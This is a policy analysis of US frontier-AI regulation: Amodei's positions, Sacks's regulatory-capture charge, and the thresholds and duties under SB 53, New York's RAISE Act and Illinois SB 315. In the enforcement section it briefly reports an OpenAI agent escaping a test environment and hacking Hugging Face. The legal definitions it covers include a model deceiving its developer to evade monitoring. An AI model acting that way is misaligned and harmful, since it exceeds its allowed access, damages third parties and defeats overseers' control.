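Amodei's January 2026 essay on the risks of powerful AI, *The Adolescence of Technology*, explained more fully what kind of regulation he wanted. He thinks governments should intervene "as surgically as possible", because rules can destroy economic value and often backfire, especially when a technology is changing fast. He would begin with transparency laws and add stronger ones only if the first laws produced evidence of specific dangers. He writes that Anthropic had tried to limit collateral damage, "for example by exempting smaller companies unlikely to produce frontier models".

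In a footnote, Amodei says that SB 53 and RAISE "do not apply at all" to companies with less than $500 million in revenue. This overstates SB 53's exemption. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that a smaller developer whose model reaches the compute threshold must still publish a high-level transparency report.

Amodei also worries in the essay that AI will concentrate economic power. He imagines AI companies, chip makers and perhaps the companies that build on them earning about $3 trillion a year, with personal fortunes in the trillions, and a small group of rich people effectively controlling government policy. His remedies include progressive taxation, philanthropy, and companies choosing to stay out of politics. He does not suggest helping new developers compete with the leading ones. The startups he discusses are again application startups, which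 he expects either to serve as "glue" that helps traditional businesses adopt AI or to replace those businesses.

Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, welcomes Amodei's principle of sparing smaller companies but questions whether the laws follow it. Frazier directs a program on AI innovation and law at the University of Texas. He points out that startups dispute the idea that revenue exemptions free them from compliance burdens. He thinks legislators should focus less on a bill's wording and more on what companies experience. He also warns that high compliance costs or vague safety standards could favor established companies and so worsen the concentration of power that Amodei fears.

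People who want stricter rules had the opposite complaint. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says Anthropic used the case for surgical regulation against SB 1047, a bill he considers remarkably surgical. He calls the company "deeply reluctant" about even very modest proposals. If he is right, Anthropic is unlikely to have been the main force behind a regulatory frenzy, at least until 2025.

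By June 2026, Amodei was arguing in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency was no longer enough, mainly because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown that frontier models pose serious risks to cybersecurity. He proposes regulating frontier AI somewhat as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Qualified third parties would test every model above a compute threshold for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a model that failed.

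This was a big change from the transparency laws, though Amodei had said it might come. In his August 2024 letter to Governor Newsom about SB 1047, he wrote that prescriptive rules like those for aircraft and cars might make sense in as little as two or three years, once people knew which safety practices worked. Amodei can use the letter to argue that he has been consistent, and Sacks can use it to argue that the light rules were always going to lead to heavy ones. But Amodei had made the later step depend on knowing which safety practices worked, and in 2026 he relied more on the evidence of danger.

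### The exchange with Gavin Baker

The argument resumed in August 2026, when the investor Gavin Baker appeared on *All-In*. Baker said several people he trusted had told him that Amodei had said Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Sacks called this "hubristic" and repeated his charge of regulatory capture. Kahn reported that Sasha de Marigny, Anthropic's communications chief, called the story "complete and utter nonsense". Baker later thanked someone on X for setting the record straight, but said the larger problem was that serious people in Silicon Valley had heard some version of the story and believed it. He thought they believed it because it was consistent with Amodei's public messaging.

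Amodei answered Baker on X on 15 August in a long two-part post. He rejects what he calls a false choice between concentrating AI in the hands of a few companies and politicians through regulation and distributing it widely. He thinks whether regulation concentrates power or checks it depends on what the rules are, and that two common views are too simple. People in Silicon Valley, he says, tend to assume that regulation means regulatory capture, which concentrates power, while many people elsewhere see regulation as a check on corporate power. As a rough analogy, he says that courts can seem stuffy and elitist but protect vulnerable people much better than mob justice does.

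He then makes a stronger claim than he had made in October. Anthropic tries "very hard", he says, to propose rules that slow down frontier companies "while *advantaging* smaller competitors". Here, at last, he is talking about challenger developers. He gives several examples:

- SB 53 and SB 1047 exempted companies below a certain level of revenue or training cost.
- Anthropic had urged the White House and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that tests AI models, to test frontier models more rigorously than less advanced ones.
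- Anthropic's preferred version of the "Pacing the Frontier" letter would control the pace of the very best models and leave developers who are catching up alone.

SB 53 is a weak example of slowing down frontier companies because, as Anthropic said when it endorsed the bill, the leading developers already did most of what it requires. Exempting smaller competitors therefore does little to help them catch up. The other two examples are better. If Anthropic has to wait for a demanding test before each release and a smaller developer does not, the smaller one has a chance to catch up.

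But that advantage may not last, because a successful challenger will eventually train a model powerful enough to need the same tests and may have far less revenue to pay for them. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article, argues that only wealthy companies could afford the testing Amodei wants. Anthropic meant the thresholds in its June proposal to prevent this. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, the rules would apply only to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOPs by companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. Cesar Fernandez, who handles Anthropic's relations with state governments, told WIRED that it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold". WIRED disagreed, because competitive frontier models now cost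 billions of dollars to develop and a handful of promising startups could meet it.

Amodei thinks AI concentrates power mainly because of the scaling laws, not regulation. The scaling laws are the finding that models improve predictably as developers use more computing power, which favors whoever can afford the most chips. Open-weight models help only somewhat, in his view, because people still need chips to run them. He also denies that he has lost the argument over policy. He supports the testing that the Trump administration was reportedly planning for frontier models. He also supports an idea from Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, for a body like FINRA, the private organization that oversees American stockbrokers.

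In the second part of the post, Amodei replies to the charge that he spreads fear. Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, reports that he pointed to essays in which he gives AI's benefits as much attention as its risks, and blamed social media clips for making him sound gloomier than he is. He thinks the public dislikes AI because people distrust companies, governments and the technology industry in general. In his view, advertising would not help, but "actually curing cancer" would. He says the fairest criticism of Anthropic and its competitors is that they have not yet delivered on their big promises.

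This is a reasonable defence of his honesty, but Anthropic's warnings also help it get the rules it wants, in the sense that nobody would propose an aviation-style regulator for a harmless product. Whether that is a fault depends on whether the warnings are true and the rules are good.

### Did Anthropic object to SB 1047's threshold?

In the August post, Amodei says that the threshold for exemption was $500 million under SB 53 and "lower for 1047 but we objected to that". Anthropic sent two letters about SB 1047 in 2024, but in neither did it object to the main threshold, which covered models costing more than $100 million to train.

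In the July letter, Anthropic comes close to saying the opposite. It describes its own safety policy, which resembled what the bill required, as "a reasonable burden for companies with the resources to train" a model above the $100 million threshold. It then uses the same figure in its own alternative to the bill. In the August letter, Amodei mentions that people had debated the threshold extensively, but he raises no objection of his own and doesn't list it among the remaining concerns.

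Amodei may have had in mind two requests in the July letter. Anthropic wanted a state agency to be able to raise the threshold later, as people learned more about the risks of large models. It also proposed the $10 million minimum for adapted models, which it said would limit the burden to "larger, better resourced companies". At the time, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill covered anyone who adapted a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations. Both requests would have helped smaller developers, but asking for the power to raise a threshold later is different from objecting to the initial threshold. Anthropic may have objected in a meeting or a phone call, but its letters do not support what Amodei wrote.

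Comparing the two figures directly is also misleading, because SB 1047's $100 million threshold applied to the cost of training a model, while SB 53's $500 million threshold applies to a company's revenue. A new developer usually spends money long before it earns much. If it spent $150 million training a large enough model and had $20 million in revenue, SB 1047 would have covered it, while SB 53 would exempt it from the heaviest duties. For new developers, this difference probably matters more than the difference in dollar amounts.

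### Sacks's rejoinders

Sacks responded to the August post by pointing out that Amodei himself had not directly addressed Baker's story about the only private company in the world. He also made his "DMV for AI" complaint then, about queues for approval and competition with China. In a remark that Kahn quoted, he said they disagreed over who should hold the technology, because Amodei thinks frontier AI is too powerful to spread widely, while Sacks and his allies think its power is the reason not to leave it in a few hands.

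The DMV comparison is unfair to Amodei in one respect, because under the tiered testing he describes, Anthropic and the other leading companies would be tested first, and a startup with a less advanced model would face lighter tests or none. But Sacks has a point about delay. If a new version of Claude waited three months for approval, the startups that build on Claude would wait three months too, even if the law did not apply to them. Amodei does not discuss how such delays would affect his own customers.

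Kahn replied that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling data and identifying AI-generated content. That weakens the suggestion that regulation would burden only the United States, although labelling rules are much lighter than requiring approval before release.

In September Sacks offered an alternative, telling Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down on their own if they thought it necessary, without asking for anything in return. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks would rely on product liability to discipline AI companies. Constantin also notes that Europe had already chosen that approach, with strict rules due to start on 9 December 2026. Sacks presumably has a narrower kind of liability in mind, since he complained in December 2025 that Colorado's law would make developers liable for what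 their customers did.

Sacks's proposal and Anthropic's 2024 position would both let companies release models without the government's approval and hold them liable if their models caused harm. In its July letter on SB 1047, Anthropic preferred liability to enforcement before harm occurs, and described the bill as mostly a way to strengthen and clarify existing tort law. Anthropic would also have required developers to publish their safety plans, a requirement that Sacks's proposal does not appear to include.

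## Which startups do the state laws cover, and what must they do?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier models, and all three laws use the same compute and revenue thresholds. A developer that reaches the compute threshold has a few basic duties whatever its revenue, and the full set if it also reaches the revenue threshold. Most startups never train a model large enough to reach the compute threshold, so the laws require nothing of them.

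### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the enacted text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A company that has trained or started training such a model is a "frontier developer". It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

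Every frontier developer has four main duties, whatever its revenue:

- When it releases a frontier model, or a substantially changed version of one, it must publish a transparency report. The report gives the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use.
- It must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority.
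- It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from its models. The law makes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.
- It must not silence or punish employees responsible for handling safety risks if they report a serious danger or a violation of the law, and it must tell those employees about their rights.

The transparency report takes little work. A company would tell its customers most of these things anyway, and it can put them in a system card, the document that many developers already publish with a new model.

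Incident reports should also be rare, because the law defines critical safety incidents narrowly. A catastrophic risk must be capable of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control. A critical safety incident occurs when such a risk has caused harm, or when someone has died or been injured because of stolen model weights or a loss of control. The only category that requires no injury or damage is a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

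Large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework covering ten topics, including how they test for dangerous capabilities, protect unreleased model weights and respond to incidents. They must follow the framework, review it every year and explain any material change within 30 days. In their transparency reports, they must also summarise their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. They must give employees a way to raise concerns anonymously.

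Only large frontier developers face SB 53's civil penalties, a reading the law firm O'Melveny shares. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation in court. A smaller developer that published no transparency report would break the law but would not risk a fine under it. An employee it had punished for reporting a danger could still sue, and the court could order the developer to pay the employee's legal fees.

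Amodei's claim that SB 53 does not apply at all to smaller companies is therefore only slightly wrong. SB 53 exempts them from the safety framework, the risk summaries and the fines, which are the parts most likely to be expensive. A frontier developer with $20 million in revenue could probably meet its remaining duties with a web page, an emergency procedure and a notice to some of its staff.

A small laboratory owned by a large technology company would count as large and lose the exemption, because affiliates include any company that controls the developer. The thresholds may also change. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions, although only the legislature can change them. In the law, legislators say they want to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but that models from such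 companies may become dangerous enough to need further legislation.

### How much computing is 10^26 operations?

Developers and researchers usually estimate training compute with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are a model's weights, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from, often parts of words. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. It then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter.

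Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model with 405 billion parameters that it released in 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs, which is 38 percent of SB 53's threshold of 10^26 FLOPs. Meta would have had to train the same model on about 41 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses 50 billion per token, training it on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 operations, or 6 percent of the threshold. That model would have more than twice as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B. A startup can therefore train quite a large model without coming under any of the three laws.

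The formula covers only the initial training. SB 53 also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Developers now do a lot of this later training, so a company near the threshold would need to add up its actual computing use.

Reaching the threshold might cost roughly $140 million in computing. This assumes that a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour, so 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours. Salaries, data and failed experiments would add to the cost. Few startups can spend that much on one model, but the price should fall as chips improve, and a fixed threshold will then cover more companies.

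### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act now uses the same two thresholds as SB 53. On 27 March 2026, Governor Hochul signed the amendment that made this change, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the original version also used computing to decide which developers were large. Switching to revenue helped challenger developers in particular.

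Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The act uses the same thresholds and adds a requirement for annual audits by an independent third party. New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but it was removed during months of negotiations in which industry had a lot of influence, according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026).

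The main differences between the three laws are these:

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports, all frontier developers | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit, large developers only | No | No | Every year |
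| Registration and fees, large developers only | No | Renewal every two years, plus a share of the state's costs | Renewal every year, plus a share of the state's costs |
| Maximum fine, large developers only | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The basic transparency report has the same contents in all three states, so a smaller developer can publish one report for all of them. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, and exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. Large developers must register with an office in the Department of Financial Services and, if privately held, name everyone with a stake of 5 percent or more.

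The audit is the largest new expense. Under the Senate-passed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, auditors check whether a large developer has complied with the law's rules on safety frameworks and transparency, but they do not decide whether a model is safe enough to release. They can see unredacted documents, and neither they nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditors' report within 30 days of receiving it.

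Illinois's SB 315 requires smaller frontier developers to publish the basic report, report incidents and protect whistleblowers, but, like California's law, it does not fine them if they fail to. Hashim writes that SB 315 "only applies to the very largest AI developers", which is true of the audits but not of these other requirements.

Lawyers describe the combined effect of the three laws differently. Levi and colleagues say that Illinois adds to an emerging patchwork of state AI laws, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) emphasises that the states share a common template. For startups the similarities matter more, because most of the differences affect only large developers. A smaller developer that reported every critical incident to each state within 72 hours would meet the ordinary deadline in all three. The laws also let states accept compliance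 with an equivalent federal rule on incident reports. State laws on frontier models do not yet impose the fifty different sets of reports and deadlines that Sacks describes, though they could if more states pass their own versions.

### Three invented companies

Suppose an application startup earns $30 million a year selling lawyers a contract-checking tool that sends each question to Claude. None of the three laws applies to the startup, because it has not trained a frontier model. They still wouldn't apply if it earned $600 million, because the revenue threshold matters only for companies that have reached the compute threshold. Anthropic has to publish the transparency report for Claude. Broader laws such as Colorado's could still apply to some application startups.

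A startup that fine-tunes an open-weight model is a harder case. Suppose another company trained the original model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations, and the startup uses 10^24 more to adapt it for medical questions. Under SB 53, a model's total includes "computing for the original training run" as well as later changes. The adapted model therefore has a total of 1.51 × 10^26 operations and is a frontier model.

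But the startup is probably not a frontier developer. Under SB 53, the developer itself must have used, or intend to use, enough computing to meet the threshold, and the startup used only 1 percent of that amount. This definition refers back to the rule for counting a model's total, though, so someone could argue that the computing used in the original training also counts toward the startup's total. Illinois's wording makes it less clear that the computing must be the developer's own.

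The ambiguity matters only when the original model is above the threshold. If the startup had adapted Llama 3.1 405B instead, the total would be about 3.9 × 10^25, and the laws would not apply under either reading. Even if the original training counted toward the startup's total, a company with little revenue would have only the basic duties. The ambiguity poses the greatest risk to a company that earns more than $500 million and fine-tunes other developers' models. It might need a full safety framework, and an annual audit in Illinois, for a model it had barely trained.

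The third company is a challenger developer that has raised $2 billion, has $20 million in revenue, and trains its own model with 2 × 10^26 operations. It is a frontier developer in all three states, but not a large one, because investment does not count as revenue. It must publish the basic report, report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. In California and Illinois it must also protect whistleblowers. It needs no safety framework or audit and pays no registration fee. The laws require much less of this company than of Anthropic, although companies like it are the supposed victims in the capture theory.

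If the company's revenue passed $500 million in 2028, it would become a large developer in 2029. It would then need a safety framework under each of the state laws, and the Illinois text would give it 90 days before the audit requirement began. It could also become a large developer immediately if a big technology company bought control of it. An ordinary minority investment probably would not have that effect, because the definition of an affiliate depends on control.

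### Compliance and enforcement so far

SB 53 is the only one of the three laws already in force, and the public disputes over compliance have centred on OpenAI rather than on startups. In February 2026, OpenAI released its model GPT-5.3-Codex with a safety report. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the release broke SB 53. The group said that OpenAI had classed the model as a high cybersecurity risk but did not appear to have put in place the safeguards against misaligned behavior required by its own safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but admitted that the wording was ambiguous.

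The allegation shows a weakness in a law that penalises companies for breaking their own plans. If precise promises expose a company to fines, it has a reason to write a vague plan, which can make violations harder to prove. Smaller developers do not have this incentive, because they do not have to write a plan.

A more serious incident followed in July 2026, when an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Legislators had made this outcome more likely in 2025, when they limited some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed this narrower definition among the amendments that answered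 opponents' concerns. If an attack by a leading company's model on another company falls outside the definition, a small developer is unlikely to file many reports.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pursued the case anyway. He opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and making deceptive promises about safety. He wants a judge to order changes to its business and make it give up any profits from the practices he calls risky. OpenAI says he is singling it out for a problem every major laboratory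 has identified.

Those accusations do not depend on SB 53's thresholds, and by its own terms SB 53 adds to the duties under other laws. So neither an exemption from the safety framework nor the repeal of SB 53 would protect a startup from a similar suit if its model hacked another company.

California is still working out how to apply the law. *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), lists which companies to cover among the decisions the state faces as it starts to implement the law. The report also discusses how detailed safety frameworks should be and how the state should sort through information about incidents. Cuéllar, now at Anthropic, co-wrote the report.

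## Did Anthropic cause the wave of state AI laws?

Anthropic was "principally responsible" for the state laws only if it mattered more than any other cause. That is very unlikely for the wave as a whole, because fewer than 2% of the laws concern frontier models and states had enacted most of their 2025 laws before Anthropic endorsed SB 53. The claim is more plausible for the frontier laws alone, though still probably wrong.

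### What the states have been passing

Sacks was right that there was a wave. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, a tracker run by a firm that follows bills for its clients, counted fewer than 200 AI bills in state legislatures in 2023, 635 in 2024 and 1,208 in 2025. Of the 2025 bills, 144 became law, up from 99 the year before, according to MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by the startup advocacy group Engine, puts the number of bills in 2026 at more than 1,500, in 45 states.

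New laws have not kept pace with new bills. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reports 109 AI laws enacted by 1 July, down from 121 by the same date in 2025. Brennen directs New York University's Center on Technology Policy, which counted 159 AI laws in all of 2025, somewhat more than MultiState did.

These totals are a poor measure of the burden on AI companies, because the trackers include laws on study committees, driverless cars and facial recognition. MultiState sorted the 144 laws of 2025 by whom they bind. The largest group, 67 laws, restricts deepfakes (realistic fake images, videos or recordings of people). Another 27 laws impose no duties on anyone, and 22 apply only to government. The other 28 impose specific duties on private companies that develop or use AI. Two of these, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, are frontier safety laws. They make up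 1.4 percent of all the AI laws that year and 7 percent of the 28.

The share is similar for bills. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) counted only bills that could affect private companies' development or use of AI, and found 210 in 42 states. Six or seven of them (2.9 percent) were about frontier and other foundation models. A separate "AI safety" category, which includes bills on safety testing and whistleblowers, accounted for another 5.4 percent. Even if all of those were about frontier models, the total would be about 8 percent.

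The table combines these shares with counts of the laws enacted in 2025. Some laws belong under more than one subject.

| Subject | Share of the 210 industry bills | Laws enacted in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | Mostly outside this count | 67 |
| Health care | 8.8% | At least 9 |
| Hiring and employment | 9.6% | None with duties specific to private employers |
| Chatbots | 3.8% | 5 |
| Frontier models | 2.9% | 2 |

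The health figure comes from MultiState's *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law* (2025), which also counted 301 deepfake bills, more than a quarter of the AI bills MultiState was tracking. The hiring entry is based on the list of private-sector duties in MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025).

In 2026 legislators turned to chatbots and children. Brennen counted more than 100 bills and 14 new laws on companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner. Most of these laws require a warning that the chatbot is not human and address risks such as self-harm and sexual content involving minors. Legislators also continued to propose bills on deepfakes, with 188 in 38 states by March, according to the Free State Foundation (2026). On frontier models, Illinois passed SB 315, and Connecticut adopted only the whistleblower protections from the California and New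 York laws. The Illinois and Connecticut laws make up less than 2 percent of the year's AI laws up to early July.

### Causes that had little to do with Anthropic

The timing weakens Sacks's claim. By Brennen's count, states had enacted 121 of their 159 AI laws of 2025, or 76 percent, by 1 July, before Anthropic published its transparency framework on 7 July and endorsed SB 53 in September. The number of bills had already more than tripled in 2024. In its best-known intervention in a state legislature that year, Anthropic wrote two letters about California's SB 1047, first asking the state to weaken the bill and then giving it qualified support.

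Legislators also had their own reasons to act. Gluck and colleagues link the chatbot bills to court cases and widely reported incidents, including a lawsuit by a Florida mother whose teenage son killed himself after a Character.AI chatbot allegedly encouraged him to. Those events are probably the best place to start when explaining a chatbot law. Laws against sexual deepfakes are even easier to explain, since few politicians want to defend such deepfakes.

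The wave also extends beyond the Democratic states that Sacks complained about. Of the 14 companion-chatbot laws in 2026, eight came from states where Republicans hold the governorship and both legislative chambers, and six from states where Democrats do. Overall, Brennen found that 61 percent of the fully Republican states and 69 percent of the fully Democratic ones had enacted an AI law by July.

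Broad laws against algorithmic discrimination, the kind Sacks disliked most, have fared badly. MultiState counted about a dozen bills in 2025 that would have placed broad duties on companies using AI, and none of the algorithmic discrimination bills became law. Virginia's came closest, but the governor vetoed it. In 2026, Colorado heavily cut back its 2024 law. If Anthropic had been leading a campaign for every kind of state AI regulation, the campaign failed on algorithmic discrimination.

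### Who was behind SB 53

Sacks's case is much stronger on SB 53, but the record still shows other people in the leading roles. Scott Wiener wrote the bill. In California, a bill's sponsors are outside groups that help develop it and campaign for it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists three for SB 53: Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. The first two work on AI policy, and the third campaigns on economic issues.

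More than fifty organisations registered their support, including the California Federation of Labor Unions, the children's media group Common Sense Media, the Future of Life Institute, Redwood Research and the University of California. A few technology startups also did, including Elicit, which makes an AI research assistant. Anthropic was the only leading AI laboratory to do so.

The nine registered opponents were all business or trade associations. Five opposed the bill outright, including the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, the Chamber of Progress and the Consumer Technology Association. The other four, including TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, would have accepted it with amendments. The register probably understates the opposition, because Transformer reported that critics mostly made their case in Wiener's office rather than in public. Andreessen Horowitz and the startup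 accelerator Y Combinator had fought SB 1047 loudly the year before.

Anthropic became involved late. SB 1047 had already passed the Senate when the company sent its first letter about it in July 2024, and SB 53 was a second attempt by the same senator. The Assembly committee had approved SB 53 by 10 votes to 0 before the September amendments weakened it, so the bill had strong support in a stricter form than the one Anthropic endorsed on 8 September. The Senate had also voted 37–0 for SB 53, but that vote is weaker evidence of this support because it was on an earlier text.

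On 5 September, three days before Anthropic endorsed SB 53, Transformer quoted Dean Ball as "roughly 75%" confident that the bill would be law by the end of the month. Ball had recently left his job as a White House AI adviser and was a prominent critic of SB 1047, so he had no obvious reason to overstate the bill's chances. If his estimate was about right, Anthropic's announcement could have raised those chances by at most 25 percentage points. That is a rough bound, since Ball may have expected the endorsement, and Anthropic could have helped the bill privately beforehand.

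### Lobbying and political money

Anthropic spent $910,000 on lobbying in Washington in the second quarter of 2025, and had also hired the firm Continental Strategy there. Gizmodo noted that OpenAI had spent more in 2024 than Anthropic had so far in 2025. Neither sum is much evidence about lobbying in Sacramento, where Anthropic's most visible contribution to SB 53 was a letter.

Larger sums went into elections, mostly from the other side of the debate. By October 2025, Silicon Valley firms had put more than $100 million into new super PACs to promote AI before the 2026 midterms, according to *Wall Street Journal* figures cited by Gizmodo. Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts if they do not coordinate with candidates. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, back one of them, Leading the Future. Hashim reports that by May 2026 it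 had spent almost $1 million supporting one Democratic congressman, Ritchie Torres, and hundreds of thousands supporting another, Rob Menendez. The amount spent on Torres was about what Anthropic spent on lobbying in a quarter.

In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. The gift makes it harder to describe Anthropic as a bystander in AI politics. But it came four months after Sacks's post, so it can't have caused the laws he was complaining about.

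Spending is a poor measure of influence here, because a company whose position is popular may need to spend very little. Andreessen Horowitz also backs the American Innovators Network, which opposed SB 315 in Illinois, but the bill still passed the state House unanimously.

### What Anthropic's support may have changed

A defender of Sacks could argue that, money aside, Anthropic's support carried weight that no other supporter's did. Unions and safety groups can call a rule reasonable, but they will never have to comply with it. A leading laboratory's support gives a nervous legislator an answer to industry groups who call the rule unworkable. The committee's analysis supports this argument, since it quotes only Anthropic out of more than fifty supporters. Amodei has also said that the company helped craft the law, which is more than endorsing it.

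The history of the two California bills is also consistent with this argument, but it doesn't settle the question because too much else changed between them. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which Anthropic had supported only with reservations, and signed SB 53, which it supported fully. But SB 53 also dropped liability for catastrophes and followed the report of a working group that Newsom had appointed. Having asked experts for a plan, he would have had trouble vetoing a mild bill based on it, even without Anthropic's support.

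Sacks could also argue more broadly that, by opposing the moratorium, Anthropic helped preserve a wide range of state laws, including ones on which it had no view. On this view, Anthropic shares responsibility even for laws it didn't write or endorse.

But it is hard to conclude from this that Anthropic was "principally" responsible. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1, so at least 49 more senators would have had to vote to keep it. The moratorium had better prospects than that margin suggests, because senators have little reason to defend a provision that is already lost, and a compromise had been close a few days earlier. But Sacks himself blamed the defeat on Republicans' dislike of Big Tech. The Senate would probably have voted the same way if Amodei had stayed silent.

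The later frontier laws are also evidence against a single company having caused the wave. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act while Anthropic had no official position on it and Clark was criticising it in public. The Secure AI Project backed SB 53, RAISE and SB 315, which makes it a more plausible common factor than Anthropic, though a small nonprofit could hardly have got three laws passed by itself either.

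By the time of SB 315, Anthropic's support was no longer unusual. OpenAI also endorsed the bill, even though it was stricter than SB 53. Hashim reports that even Build American AI, an arm of Leading the Future, expressed support after the bill passed. Sacks could reply that Anthropic went first and that its rivals gave in only after SB 53 had made such laws normal. He may be partly right, since OpenAI had not supported SB 53 before it became law. But that would make Anthropic an early supporter of a small group of laws, which is much less than he alleged.

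Hashim partly blames the opponents of regulation, arguing that they spent a year blocking any federal law and so left states more room to pass stronger ones. Clark had given much the same reason for supporting SB 53. In May 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, was offering mandatory transparency in return for a moratorium on state laws. Hashim thought the Illinois bill had made that offer untenable, because safety advocates would now expect audits as well.

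By July 2026, 29 states had enacted an AI law that year, down from 39 at the same point in 2025. Brennen thinks the federal preemption campaign may be part of the reason. He also suspects that the campaign steered legislators toward child safety and data centers, which Trump's December order had listed among the subjects states could keep regulating. If so, the White House had more influence than Anthropic over what most of the 2026 laws covered.

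## Do AI rules of this kind harm startups?

Sacks could be right that state AI laws harm startups even if Anthropic had little to do with most of those laws. Broad rules on data and automated decisions probably impose real costs on some small companies. There is much less evidence about SB 53, because no published study appears to have measured its effect on startups. That effect has probably been small so far, since the law places few or no duties on small companies.

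### How a law could harm a startup

The simplest way such rules could harm startups is through fixed costs, which take a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. A cost of $1 million a year is 5 percent of revenue for a company that earns $20 million and 0.002 percent for one that earns $50 billion. A very young company could not pay it. According to Engine, the average seed-stage startup, which has only recently attracted outside investors, has about $55,000 a month for all its expenses, or $660,000 a year.

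SB 53 avoids most of this problem by reserving its expensive duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. If those duties cost $1 million a year, a company just above that threshold, with $600 million in revenue, would pay 0.17 percent of its revenue. That is a much larger share than the biggest developers would pay, but it is unlikely to decide whether the company survives.

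Differing state rules add a second cost, mostly for finding out what each state requires. Engine considers this inconsistency a bigger problem for startups than any single rule. Suppose a lawyer who charges $400 an hour needs 20 hours to study each state's law and adapt a product to it. Doing this for twelve states would cost $96,000, nearly two months of the average seed-stage startup's budget.

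Small developers face little variation among the frontier laws but a lot among the chatbot laws. Engine reports that Oregon lets individuals sue under its law, while Georgia's covers chatbots embedded in other products and has no exemption. Engine also reports that in Tennessee, knowingly training an AI to provide emotional support can be a felony, and people can sue for $150,000 in damages. A startup that sells a tutoring or customer-service chatbot has good reason to worry about such laws, even if it is far below SB 53's compute threshold.

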